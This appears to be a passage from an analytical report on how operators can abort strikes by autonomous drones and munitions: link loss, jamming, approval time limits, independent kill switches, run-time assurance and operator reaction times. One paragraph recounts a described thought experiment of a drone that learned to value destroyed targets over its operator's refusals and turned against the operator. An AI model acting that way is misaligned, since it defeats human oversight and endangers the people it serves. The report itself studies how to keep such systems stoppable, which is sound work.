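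Even when a weapon can be aborted after launch, that option is better treated as a way to limit the harm from a mistake than as one of the checks that make a strike safe to approve. Using it to justify a quicker check of the target's identity would be making the trade that the Joint Chiefs tell planners not to offer.

### Loitering munitions that can turn away

A loitering munition is generally easier to call off than a missile. Many models carry a camera that shows the operator the target right up to the dive. If the operator calls off the attack in time, the munition can use its engine and wings to climb and circle again, so the operator doesn't have to choose another impact point immediately. Manufacturers call this a wave-off or an abort.

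Whether a weapon can be called off after release varies, even between two loitering munitions from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a sales brochure, describes a camera-guided munition that can search for up to nine hours under remote human supervision and "may be aborted if required". An IAI press release adds that the HAROP's control shelter lets operators engage or abort in real time to avoid collateral damage. IAI (2025) advertises the Harpy as a "fully autonomous", "Fire and Forget" weapon that finds and attacks radar transmitters, and lists no abort function among its highlights. Mönch's *Operational Loitering Munition for Naval Applications*, a trade report, draws the same contrast between the two.

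The Harpy may have an abort function that the brochure doesn't mention, but an operator would have little basis for using it. The Harpy homes in on radio emissions, and its listed seeker has no camera that could show people next to the radar. According to IAI, forces can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location, so the operator may not know in advance which radar it will attack. The important human decisions are where and when to launch it and which emissions it may attack.

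IAI does not say how late in the Harop's dive an abort still works. The company says the Harop overcomes communication problems because it is immune to satellite navigation jamming. That immunity would keep the munition on course, but an abort command travels over a different radio link, which an enemy could still jam.

The smaller Mini Harpy combines the two approaches, with a camera and a radar-homing seeker. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists "abort and re-attack capabilities", and Janes quoted the company as saying that operators keep control "up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". This cannot be literally true, because a munition turning at 1 g moves only about 5 metres off its path in the last second, and this one carries a 7-kilogram warhead. IAI also offers fully autonomous operation as an option. It is unclear whether an operator can still step in when the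 aircraft is in that mode, so a late abort might be possible on some missions but not others.

It is less clear how late an operator can call off a strike by the American Switchblade 600. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, advertises a wave-off that lets the operator break off an attack and try again, but operators of early versions gave up control in the final dive. The software may take over the steering during the dive while the operator can still cancel the strike, or the wave-off may work only until the dive begins.

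A buyer could test any of these weapons fairly simply. Operators would order a wave-off at 10, 5, 3 and 2 seconds before impact, with a realistic radio delay, and observers would record how far the munition passed from the target. The makers' advertising gives no such figures for any of the four weapons, so the latest point at which one "can be aborted" could be anywhere from just before the dive to the last two seconds.

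### Missiles that check the target themselves

A few missiles can break off an attack without an order. The best-known is Storm Shadow, an Anglo-French cruise missile that strikes fixed targets such as bunkers and bridges. Planners program its route and target before take-off. Once the standard version is launched, the crew cannot redirect it or order it to destroy itself, so only its onboard systems can call off the attack.

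Near the target, the Storm Shadow missile climbs, drops its nose cover and uses an infrared camera to compare the scene ahead with stored information about the target. If the two match, it dives. If it cannot find a match and planners have judged the risk to civilians to be high, it flies to a crash point they chose in advance. This is a full abort option, since people set its conditions, and it works without a radio link or anyone watching a screen. No public figures seem to exist for how often a Storm Shadow has diverted itself in combat or failed to do so when it should have.

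The check can catch position errors. If the missile has drifted off course, or someone has mistyped the coordinates but stored the right image, the scene will probably not match. The check may also catch a target that has changed a great deal, such as a building flattened by an earlier strike. Smoke or fog could also prevent a match, and the missile would then abandon a valid target. That is safer for civilians than hitting the wrong one, but a commander who needed the target destroyed might be tempted to loosen the matching threshold.

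Image matching cannot detect an error in the choice of target. If planners mistake a school for a headquarters and load a picture of the school, the missile will find a close match. Matching also would not show that a real headquarters had filled with refugees overnight, since the walls and roof would look the same.

Designers would find it harder to build a similar check for the bus, because nobody has a stored picture of a vehicle that the aircraft found under some trees ten minutes ago. The missile could compare the vehicle with a general model of a launcher, but the aircraft's software had already done that and mistaken the bus for one. A second comparison would add little if it used the same model and a similar image. It could add more if the missile had a different kind of sensor, or a separately trained program that looked for signs of a civilian vehicle, such as a row of windows.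 The missile would also be much closer to the vehicle and might see it from a better angle. It would still have to recognise the bus early enough to turn away, and it would need somewhere else to go.

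## What happens when the radio link fails?

Most stop options described so far depend on a radio link between the operator and the aircraft or its weapon. When the link fails, the aircraft does whatever its designers programmed for that case, and the operator can no longer change it.

Uncrewed aircraft routinely lose their radio link, seldom with serious consequences, according to The Register (2010). In September 2017, however, a crew in Nevada lost the satellite link to a Predator drone about a minute after taking over from the previous crew, and the aircraft crashed. The cause of the link loss was still unknown when the Air Force released its findings, according to Air Force Times' *Predator drone crashed after signal loss, report says* (2019).

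### Why links fail near the target

A jammer drowns out the operator's signal at the aircraft's receiver. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if the operator is 200 km away and an equally powerful jammer is 10 km away, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times stronger. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes can make up much of the difference, but the link becomes more likely to fail as the aircraft approaches a defended target. In a June 2026 account of Ukrainian drone strikes, RBC-Ukraine reported that jamming is often heaviest near static targets.

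A direct radio link needs a roughly clear line between the two antennas, so distance and terrain can break it. For an aircraft at 10,000 metres, the radio horizon is about 410 km away. At 100 metres, where the aircraft is harder to detect by radar, the horizon is about 41 km away, and a hill can block the signal at shorter range. A satellite link avoids this horizon limit but adds delay, and an enemy can jam it too.

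Stealth aircraft may also stop transmitting deliberately, because transmissions can reveal their position. They can still receive signals while silent, so an operator might be able to send a stop command. But the operator would have no live picture showing that the supposed launcher was a bus, and no confirmation that the command had arrived.

Militaries most want autonomy when radio links are likely to fail. Hall, an analyst on the US Joint Staff, predicted in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that fighting with degraded communications would drive the need for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, agreed in April 2026 that this is the strongest operational case for autonomy, but pointed out that no human can step in as a fail-safe under those conditions.

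### What the aircraft can do instead

Designers first have to decide how much silence counts as a lost link. With a limit of half a second, the aircraft will abandon attacks over harmless dropouts, but with a limit of a minute, it may act on an old approval that no one can withdraw. Once the limit passes, there are five main choices.

| Programmed response | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and carry on flying | No attack starts without a person, and the aircraft can still gather information | An enemy can protect a target by jamming |
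| Return to base | The air force usually gets its aircraft back | The mission ends, even if the link would soon have recovered |
| Loiter and retry | Climbing or leaving the jammed area may restore the link | Circling burns fuel and exposes the aircraft to air defences |
| Continue an approved attack | Jamming cannot save a target that a person has already checked | Nobody can withdraw the approval if the scene changes |
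| Continue searching and attacking | The aircraft stays useful under constant jamming | Software alone decides what to attack |

Designers can combine these. An aircraft might hold fire, climb, try to reconnect for two minutes and then fly home. These steps may fail, because whatever cut the link may also have damaged the aircraft. In June 2015 a fuel leak on a Predator caught fire and damaged its electrical system, data link and flight controls. A U.S. Air Force investigation found that the damage prevented the aircraft from flying its emergency route for a lost link.

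Under consent control, the aircraft needs the operator's approval to fire, so losing the link before approval prevents the shot. Under veto control, the aircraft fires unless the operator objects, so a lost link can block the objection and let the shot go ahead. To address this, designers of a veto system can have the operator's console send a regular "still connected" signal. The aircraft would treat the operator's silence as permission only if that signal had arrived throughout the objection period, so jamming the link would stop the countdown.

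One objection to holding fire is that it rewards jamming. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, answers that enemies already jam sensors and navigation as well as radio links, and that keeping full authority to attack on poor evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission." Oktenli proposes that the aircraft lose only the permissions that the missing evidence supported. It could still navigate, track a target, relay data or return, and it might attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

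This reduces the drawback but does not remove it, because a real launcher protected by a jammer might survive long enough to fire at a city. Commanders who face that threat will want the aircraft to continue its attack, and they may have a good case when the target is a large warship in the open sea.

Designers also need a rule for when the link comes back. Oktenli recommends removing permissions at once and restoring them slowly, after the evidence has stayed good for some time or the operator has given fresh input. Otherwise an enemy could make the aircraft repeatedly lose and regain permission to attack by switching a jammer on and off. Under veto control, for example, half a second of clear signal should not resume the countdown, because the operator needs time to review the new situation.

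### When the approval outlasts the link

The hardest case is when the scene changes after the operator has approved an attack and the link has failed. Suppose the operator approves the strike on the suspected launcher, and jamming cuts the link two seconds later. The vehicle then pulls out from under the trees, and the aircraft's camera clearly shows a row of windows, which suggests that the vehicle is not a launcher, but no person can see the image.

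The United States used to have an explicit rule for link loss. The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft, after losing communications, could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This rule would not have protected the bus, because an operator had selected it as a target.

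The Department of Defense's current *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) omits that sentence. The practical change may be small, since a semi-autonomous weapon is still limited by definition to targets that an operator has selected. The directive also requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area to end it or ask the operator again. With the link down, the aircraft cannot ask, so it would have to end the attack. The directive sets no standard time or distance, so commanders and designers have to choose them.

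One way to choose is to work out how far the target could have gone. If the aircraft loses sight of a vehicle that can drive at 50 km/h, the area in which it might be grows with the square of the time:

| Time since anyone last saw it | Greatest distance travelled | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 140 m | 0.06 km² |
| 1 minute | 830 m | 2 km² |
| 20 minutes | 17 km | 870 km² |

Ten seconds after the aircraft loses sight of a vehicle, a similar vehicle in the same small area is probably the same one. In the Just Security example of the scattered tank formation, the gap is 20 minutes, and by then the aircraft would be searching an area larger than New York City for something that resembled the original target. At that point it is selecting a new target, even if the software still stores the old approval. An approval for a moving vehicle should therefore expire within a minute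 or so of the aircraft losing sight of it.

The missile should reach its target, not just be released, before the approval expires. If an approval lasts 60 seconds and the missile flies for 25, the aircraft should fire no later than 35 seconds after the approval.

A limit on area, such as a circle of 200 metres around where the operator saw the target, adds some protection. However, an enemy who jams the radio link will often jam satellite navigation too, and the aircraft may then be unable to determine its position. An onboard clock keeps working, so the time limit is more dependable.

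Neither limit would necessarily have saved the bus, which was only a few metres and a few seconds away from where the operator had approved the attack. Oktenli proposes a stricter rule, under which an approval lapses if the camera image, target track, navigation data or software version it was based on changes before the shot. Taken literally, this would block every attack, since the camera image changes many times a second. A designer would have to list the changes that matter, such as a break in the track, people entering the blast area or a parked vehicle starting to move.

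A rule to abort if a stationary target starts moving would have saved the bus passengers. The aircraft would only have had to detect the movement, which software does far more reliably than recognising a bus. But the rule would also spare a real launcher that drove off, so an air force hunting launchers might well reject it. For a bridge or a bunker, the operator's identification can stay valid for days, but the estimate of who is nearby may be out of date within minutes.

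No public figure seems to exist for how long an approval lasts on either of the American CCA designs.

### Operation Spiderweb

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, is probably the best-known example of drones continuing an attack after link loss. The operators controlled the drones over mobile-phone networks, and dev.ua reported a considerable signal delay. The drones used ArduPilot, widely available autopilot software that can follow set waypoints and includes routines for link loss.

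It is less certain how much the software did alone. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that their warheads went off automatically on reaching a designated target. Janes thought operators probably took manual control for the final approach, and President Zelensky emphasised the role of individual pilots. These accounts could all be true of different drones, but the SBU did not say how many completed their missions without a pilot.

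If the SBU's account is right, these drones continued an approved attack and did not search for new targets. Conditions were unusually favourable because the bombers were large, parked and easy to tell from civilian vehicles, and the SBU had reportedly studied the shapes of particular models beforehand. The operation is therefore weak evidence that the same method would be safe on a road.

Onboard guidance has since moved closer to searching for targets. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that could lock onto a target chosen by an operator and follow it after losing the signal, but could not tell targets apart on their own. A year later, RBC-Ukraine described Ukrainian drones whose software takes over near a designated map square, looks for a type of equipment such as a launcher or a radar, marks it and dives.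 A person has approved the place and the type of target, but not the particular vehicle. RBC-Ukraine reported that the software can also recognise decoys, but gave no error rates.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U drone may go further, but much of what outsiders know about it comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is examining an enemy's weapon in wartime. The physical evidence is fairly good. Ukraine has recovered V2Us and published details of their parts, which include a camera, a satellite navigation module and a Chinese minicomputer built around an American Nvidia processor. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence also says the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*), but the presence of a capable computer does not prove this claim about its software.

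Sources also disagree about whether an operator can reach the drone at all:

- **No operator link.** CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian technical analysis that found none of the communication parts needed for operator control. Together with the drone's behaviour in combat, this led CSIS to judge that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.
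- **An operator link.** UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that operators can take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* lists a radio relay among the parts.

The most likely explanation is that Russia has built more than one version, since CSIS also says that Russia keeps changing how it uses the drone. Once a V2U without a receiver is launched, only the limits its crew programmed or fire from the defenders can stop it.

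The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, collects press reports from that September of V2U drones attacking a market and injuring people. The reports do not establish why the drones attacked the market. The software may have mistaken it for a military target, or the crew may have sent the drones there on purpose.

### Three aircraft that stopped obeying

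When an aircraft neither responds to its operator nor follows its lost-link routine, the only way left to stop it is to destroy it. Air forces have done this several times.

On 13 September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, by Chivers, Gall and colleagues, describes the incident using leaked military reports. The Reaper, which carried Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs, had lost its satellite link and was heading for Tajikistan. After its pilot tried repeatedly to reconnect, commanders sent an F-15E fighter. Controllers picked an unpopulated area, and the fighter's missile destroyed the Reaper's engine. The link then came back, and the controllers steered the aircraft into a mountainside.

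The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* confirms that crews lost control of the aircraft and that it was brought down deliberately, and mentions no reports of civilian injuries. A spokesman told Smithsonian magazine, in *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, that the order came only after crews had exhausted every option for regaining control. This is the clearest success of the three cases, but the Reaper was flying a steady course over a thinly populated area, and there was time to bring in a fighter from Bagram Airfield. It was also not attacking anything, so the shootdown prevented a border crossing rather than a strike.

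On 2 August 2010, operators lost the link to a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. The helicopter should have flown back to base automatically, but it flew about 23 miles the wrong way and entered restricted airspace around Washington. FlightGlobal (2010) quoted the Navy as blaming a "software anomaly" for the aircraft's failure to follow its programmed procedures. According to sUAS News' *Fire Scout to resume flying at Yuma* (2010), the operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and ordered the helicopter to land, which it did without damage. ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) reported that the helicopter had been out of control for roughly 30 minutes and was apparently unarmed.

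A spare control station could still send the Fire Scout commands, so nobody had to shoot it down near Washington, where falling wreckage could have killed people on the ground. When a radio link fails, a spare control station is likely to be useful more often than a fighter jet.

The evidence about Russia's S-70 is weaker. In early October 2024, video from eastern Ukraine showed one aircraft shooting down another near Kostiantynivka. The wreckage was that of an S-70, a fighter-sized stealth combat drone. Early accounts misidentified it, including ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*, which reported a Ukrainian official's statement that a Russian bomber had been shot down. Many reports identified the attacker as a Russian Su-57 fighter, though Jennings noted in *Ukraine conflict* that its type could not be confirmed from the video.

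RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) states that Russia shot down its own S-70 drone after it flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory. That is probably right, but BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reported that neither government had officially commented. The BBC cited analysts for the claim that Russia lost control of the drone, possibly because of jamming, and described the motive of keeping it out of enemy hands as an assumption. If that assumption is correct, Russia destroyed the drone to protect its secrets rather than the people below. The wreck landed on a house, which caught fire, and the debris reportedly included a glide bomb.

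### Destruction as a stop option

Destroying the aircraft is far too slow to stop most mistaken strikes. Someone has to notice that the aircraft is out of control, give up on reconnecting, find a fighter and get permission to fire, and in the bus example there were only seconds to act. A CCA may have a crewed fighter flying beside it, as the S-70 seems to have had, which would save the time needed to send one. Even so, the fighter's missile might take 10 or 20 seconds to arrive, and shooting down the CCA would not stop a weapon it had already released.

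Destroying the aircraft is more useful for preventing the next strike, or for keeping an armed aircraft away from a city or a border. An air force that relies on this option should decide beforehand who can give the order and where the wreckage may fall. Choosing those areas can be hard in practice. Drone Wars' *Drone Crash Database* lists a Bayraktar TB2 that Ukraine shot down over Kyiv in May 2023 after losing control of it.

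A self-destruct device would act faster than a fighter, but the command to trigger it has to travel over a radio link, which may have failed. If the device instead triggered automatically whenever the link failed, an enemy could destroy a whole formation by jamming its radio links.

An operator can also trigger the device by accident. In a 2011 report, the Pentagon's test office described how a Fire Scout operator's headset cord touched the space bar and started the aircraft's self-destruct countdown. UAS Vision quotes the report as attributing this to a software fault that made the space bar act like the enter key. The aircraft survived because completing the procedure took several more steps, according to Fox News' *Single Keystroke Nearly Self-Destructs Unmanned Navy Copter*. Those extra steps would also slow an operator who needed to destroy the aircraft quickly.

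## How many stop options are enough?

Two stop options that fail for different reasons can protect better than five that fail for the same reason. A worked example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose an operator has three ways to stop a strike, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the others more likely, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

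Now suppose all three stop options need the same radio link, which is down 5% of the time. None of them works while the link is down, and the rest of the time they all fail together in 0.1% of cases, as before. The total chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times as high as without the shared link.

The operator also has to notice that something is wrong. If the operator notices 40% of wrong targets in time, the stops prevent 0.40 × 0.949, or about 38%, of wrong strikes.

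| Arrangement | Wrong strikes stopped |
|---|---|
| One stop | 34% |
| Three stops | 38% |
| Ten stops | 38% |
| Three stops and a link that never fails | 40% |
| Three stops and an operator who notices 60% of wrong targets | 57% |
| Three stops and an onboard rule that catches 30% of wrong targets by itself | 57% |

Going from three stop options to ten achieves almost nothing. An onboard rule, such as aborting if a parked target starts moving, helps a lot because it depends on neither the link nor the operator. The calculation assumes that the rule is as likely to catch errors the operator misses as errors the operator sees.

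The 5% figure is probably optimistic for a defended target, where jamming tends to be worst. Extra automatic stops can also block valid attacks. If three checks each wrongly block 5% of valid attacks, together they block about 14%, and a commander might start switching them off.

### Causes that stops share

When a single cause defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Several such causes could each defeat more than one of the stops available on an autonomous combat aircraft.

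| Shared cause | What it can defeat together | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| The radio link fails | A veto, a cancel command, a new aim point sent to a missile | Limits and time-outs stored on board |
| The software mislabels the target | Limits on target type, rule checks that rely on the label | Limits on area and time, a different sensor |
| One operator is misled or distracted | The identity check, the approval, the cancellation | A second person with a separate view |
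| The main computer freezes | The cancel command, the lost-link routine | A stop with its own processor and receiver |
| Satellite navigation fails | Area limits, the route home | A clock |

Duplicating a safeguard removes only some of these causes. A second computer running the same program protects against a broken chip but not against a bug, because both computers have the bug. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, cites the nuclear industry's experience with digital controls, where the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every identical copy. The established defence is design diversity, the use of different designs for the same job.

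The problem grows with the size of the fleet. Scharre warns that a fault in one autonomous weapon could exist in every other weapon of the same type, so many could fail at once. If every aircraft in a formation runs the same identification software, checking a target with a second aircraft adds little assurance. Software from another company would be a better check, although both programs might still make the same mistake if they were trained on similar pictures.

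### What the safety standards ask for

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets out the US military's standard method for deciding whether a hazard is acceptable. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, then look up the combination in a table. Anything that could kill someone, such as an attack on a bus, is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity levels. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million.

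| Probability of a catastrophic mishap | Risk level |
|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High |
| Remote | Serious |
| Improbable | Medium |

Before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, a representative of the future users has to agree formally.

The illustrative aircraft would do badly on this scale. Suppose its software proposes a wrong target in one attack out of 1,000, and 62% of those wrong attacks go ahead. The aircraft would then make about six wrong strikes in 10,000 attacks, or 600 times the one-in-a-million level. To reach that level, stops alone would have to catch 99.9% of wrong targets, which is impossible if the operator notices only 40%. Most of the improvement would have to come from better identification or from not using the aircraft where buses drive.

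The standard also ranks ways to reduce risk. Removing the hazard through design comes first, followed by changing the design to reduce it, adding engineered safety features, and providing warnings. Procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone for a catastrophic hazard. Although an abort button is an engineered feature, telling operators to watch the screen for reasons to press it is a procedure.

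Engineers cannot estimate software's chance of failure from historical data, as they can for hardware, so they rate it by how much it controls and whether anything independent can step in. For a catastrophic hazard, software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to act needs the same thorough checking as software that nobody can stop. This includes analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. Engineers may omit the code analysis if a separate person or controller must complete each command and the system also has redundant, independent safeguards.

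Consent control seems to meet the first of those conditions. It is less clear that it meets the second, because an operator who sees only the frames the targeting software selected provides little independent safeguard against that software.

### The precepts for unmanned systems

More specific advice appears in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which updates the 2007 safety guide. Four of its precepts bear directly on stopping a strike:

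- **Aborting:** Operators should be able to abort the system's mission "if appropriate and feasible".
- **Design of the abort:** The system should include "an abort function that transitions the system to a safe state".
- **Safe states:** People should treat the system as "unsafe until a safe state can be verified". An operator who has pressed abort should therefore wait for confirmation before assuming that the weapon is safe.
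- **Weapon release:** Weapons should fire only "with human consent", or with the consent of a "control entity" applying criteria that the operator has set or checked.

A control entity can be software, so the last precept, read literally, lets one program approve another program's shot if an operator set the criteria beforehand. But the guide also states a preference for human control of firing and says the operator should always be able to take back authority delegated to AI.

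The guide's closest answer to "how many?" is its advice on preventing unwanted launches. It recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch by itself. It also recommends that firing require at least two messages in the right order, each from a separate action. A short circuit or an accidental bump is unlikely to produce both. But these measures would not have protected the bus, because the operator meant to fire and would have sent both messages.

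The guide is unclear about whether software may arm a weapon by itself. It advises that the arm and fire messages "both" should not originate on the launching aircraft, which could mean that neither may come from the aircraft, or only that one must come from elsewhere. Under the second reading, the aircraft's software could arm the weapon and leave only the fire command to a person.

There is no recommended number of abort options. The guide suggests considering whether several operators should be able to cease fire, but only for range testing and training. A second person with a stop button seems at least as useful over a real road, where nobody knows in advance what a given vehicle is.

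These precepts are advisory. A program can depart from one if it documents its engineering reasons and the official responsible for accepting the risk approves.

### Keeping the stop separate from the software

The Department of Defense recommends separating the operator's override from the AI software so the override works even if the AI would otherwise prevent an abort. It adds that the override may need its own command pathway to avoid a common-cause failure.

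A designer could keep a stop option independent of the main software by adding a small second processor that has its own radio receiver and controls power to the weapon release circuit. The main software could request a shot, but it could not restore power that the operator had cut. The second processor would run a short, fixed program that engineers could test thoroughly, and updates to the main software would not change it.

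In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a drone that had learned to value destroyed targets above its operator's refusals, and so turned against the operator. Hamilton later called this a thought experiment, and the Air Force said that no such simulation had taken place, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...*

The story is not evidence of how real drones behave, but a stop still must not depend on the software it is meant to stop. If "cancel" is just another message to the mission software, and an ordinary software crash has frozen that software halfway through an attack, nothing will act on the message.

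A separate stop button is not enough, because the operator also needs a reason to press it. If the software that mislabelled the bus also draws a box marked "launcher" around it and crops the video, the operator must judge the target from evidence that the software has altered. The guide recommends an independent display of the aircraft's location, mode and weapon status. A designer could add an unlabelled camera view that the targeting software cannot alter. This view would use more of the radio link's capacity, which may be scarce.

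### Software that can overrule the autonomy

Some safeguards need no operator. In the Simplex architecture, a complex program that engineers cannot fully verify flies the aircraft while simpler software monitors it. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the simpler software switches control to a backup that engineers have verified. The general method is called run-time assurance.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report testing a version of this on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, works as follows:

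1. Engineers express each limit as a number that is positive while the aircraft is within the limit. For an altitude floor, the number could be the aircraft's height above the floor.
2. The software predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, such as returning to level flight.
3. If the manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within its limits with room to spare, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged.
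4. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre. The mixture runs from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does.

Because the mixing is gradual, the pilot can fly close to a limit without the software suddenly taking over. The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on g-force, altitude and area. In some scenarios a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. That is good evidence that this kind of limit works, but the pilot was a person, and an AI pilot might push against the limits in ways nobody thought to try.

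Such a monitor is much harder to build for target identity because it would need its own image recognition. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that run-time assurance works because the monitor is more trustworthy than the software it watches, but many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning. If engineers could build a bus detector that they trusted more than the targeting software, they would probably use it in the targeting software.

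A monitor can be useful even if it only checks for signs of a civilian vehicle and holds fire when it finds any. It would raise many false alarms, but a false alarm before weapon release only requires a second look.

### The safety pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA used the same X-62A to test AI pilots in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently of its software. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that machine learning was previously prohibited in flight-critical systems partly because such independent control was lacking.

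Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that two pilots sat in the jet's cockpit, monitored the systems and switched between AI agents, but never had to take over flying. The jet made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The team could probably work that fast because the pilots' safety did not depend on every new version working correctly.

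It is encouraging that the switch went unused, but 21 flights are not many. If the AI needed a human takeover on 13% of flights, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 21. The record also doesn't show how well the pilots would have done in an emergency. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second.

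A pilot cannot do much in a second, so test planners try to provide more time. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a formation-flying test, treats collision-avoidance software as the main protection and a human safety pilot as the last line of defense. The plan keeps extra distance between the aircraft so that a pilot has room to recover if the test breaks a safety boundary. The equivalent for a strike would be a longer delay between approval and weapon release.

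The safety pilots had advantages that a CCA operator lacks. They sat in the aircraft, so their switch didn't depend on a radio link, and they could see and feel a dangerous manoeuvre. They were also guarding against a crash, which is easier to recognise than a wrong target. The tests support giving people a separate way to disengage the AI, but they provide little evidence that a distant operator would use it in time.

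### Pausing instead of stopping

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people tend to let a process run rather than use an emergency stop when restarting is slow or awkward. Herrmann recommends a third option, a temporary intervention from which the system can easily resume.

Herrmann gives the example of the emergency brake assistant in trucks, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the assistant off there and forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended it briefly and then restored it automatically would avoid this.

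An operator who is only slightly worried that the launcher is a bus may think aborting the mission is excessive. The aircraft might fly home, a real launcher might escape, and someone would have to explain the decision. A pause would hold the weapon while the aircraft kept tracking the vehicle, typically delaying the strike by a few seconds. Operators could then act on a doubt instead of waiting until they were sure. In the worked example, if a pause option raised the share of wrong targets on which operators intervened from 40% to 60%, it would do far more good than seven extra abort buttons.

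The Department of Defense guide does not separate these functions clearly. Its explanation of the abort precept covers everything from disabling the system to self-destruction, and its example is a "kill/abort switch" that requires two actions in a set order to prevent accidental use. Requiring two actions is sensible for self-destruction, because an accident destroys the aircraft. A single press should be enough for a pause, because an accidental pause does little harm and a single press would save time when the operator has only seconds.

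Unlike the brake assistant paused by Herrmann's truck button, a paused aircraft should stay paused until the operator approves the attack again. The brake assistant can safely switch itself back on because it protects people when it is on, but an attack that resumed by itself after 20 seconds would go ahead by default, as under veto control.

Pausing also works only before release, except perhaps with a loitering munition that still accepts a wave-off.

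If pausing is easy, operators might do it too often. Someone supervising eight aircraft might pause all eight and fall steadily behind. Herrmann suggests recording interventions and treating frequent, similar ones as a sign that the system needs changing. If operators keep pausing when the software reports launchers under trees, engineers should look at how it identifies vehicles there.

Herrmann's argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and none of the examples involves weapons. An air force could test the idea fairly cheaply in a simulator. It could give half the crews a pause button and the other half only an abort, mix some buses in with the launchers, and compare how many wrong strikes each group stopped and how many real launchers got away.

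## Can the operator recognise a wrong target in time?

An operator can stop a mistaken strike only if evidence of the mistake appears early enough and the operator believes it over the software's label. The worked example in the previous section assumed that operators notice 40% of wrong targets in time. There seems to be no public figure for the real share on any autonomous combat aircraft, so the best evidence comes from timing calculations and experiments on other tasks.

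### The time budget

Five things use up time when someone stops a strike, and their total must fit into the time left before impact:

picture delay + recognition + decision + command delay + time for the stop to take effect ≤ time left

The table uses invented numbers for the bus example, with the missile already in flight.

| Step | Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Picture delay | 1 | Video of the bus's windows travels to the operator's screen |
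| Recognition | 4 | The operator realises that the vehicle is a bus |
| Decision | 3 | The operator decides to call off the missile |
| Command delay | 1 | The order travels back |
| Taking effect | 5 | The missile turns far enough away |
| **Total** | **14** | |

If the windows become visible 12 seconds before impact, the stop comes 2 seconds too late, but if they become visible at 20 seconds, it comes with 6 seconds to spare.

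The two radio delays and the missile's turn take 7 seconds, which leaves the operator less time to decide. The operator in this example needs 7 seconds to decide. An error visible with 20 seconds left allows 13 seconds, which is enough, but an error visible with 12 seconds left allows only 5.

Revealing the error earlier would help far more than better radios, since halving both delays saves only one second. An aircraft that flew around the trees for a side view before asking for approval might show the operator the windows minutes before impact instead of seconds.

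Before release, the last step takes almost no time because the aircraft only has to hold its fire. The total falls to about 9 seconds, but the whole process has to finish before release.

A margin of 6 seconds may also be too short for some operators, because response times vary between people and the same person is slower when tired or unsure. If one operator in ten needed 14 seconds or more to recognise the bus and decide, slightly more than one in ten would miss the 13-second window. Designers should therefore plan for slow responses rather than average ones, and measure response time from when the error appears on the screen, even if the operator is looking at another screen.

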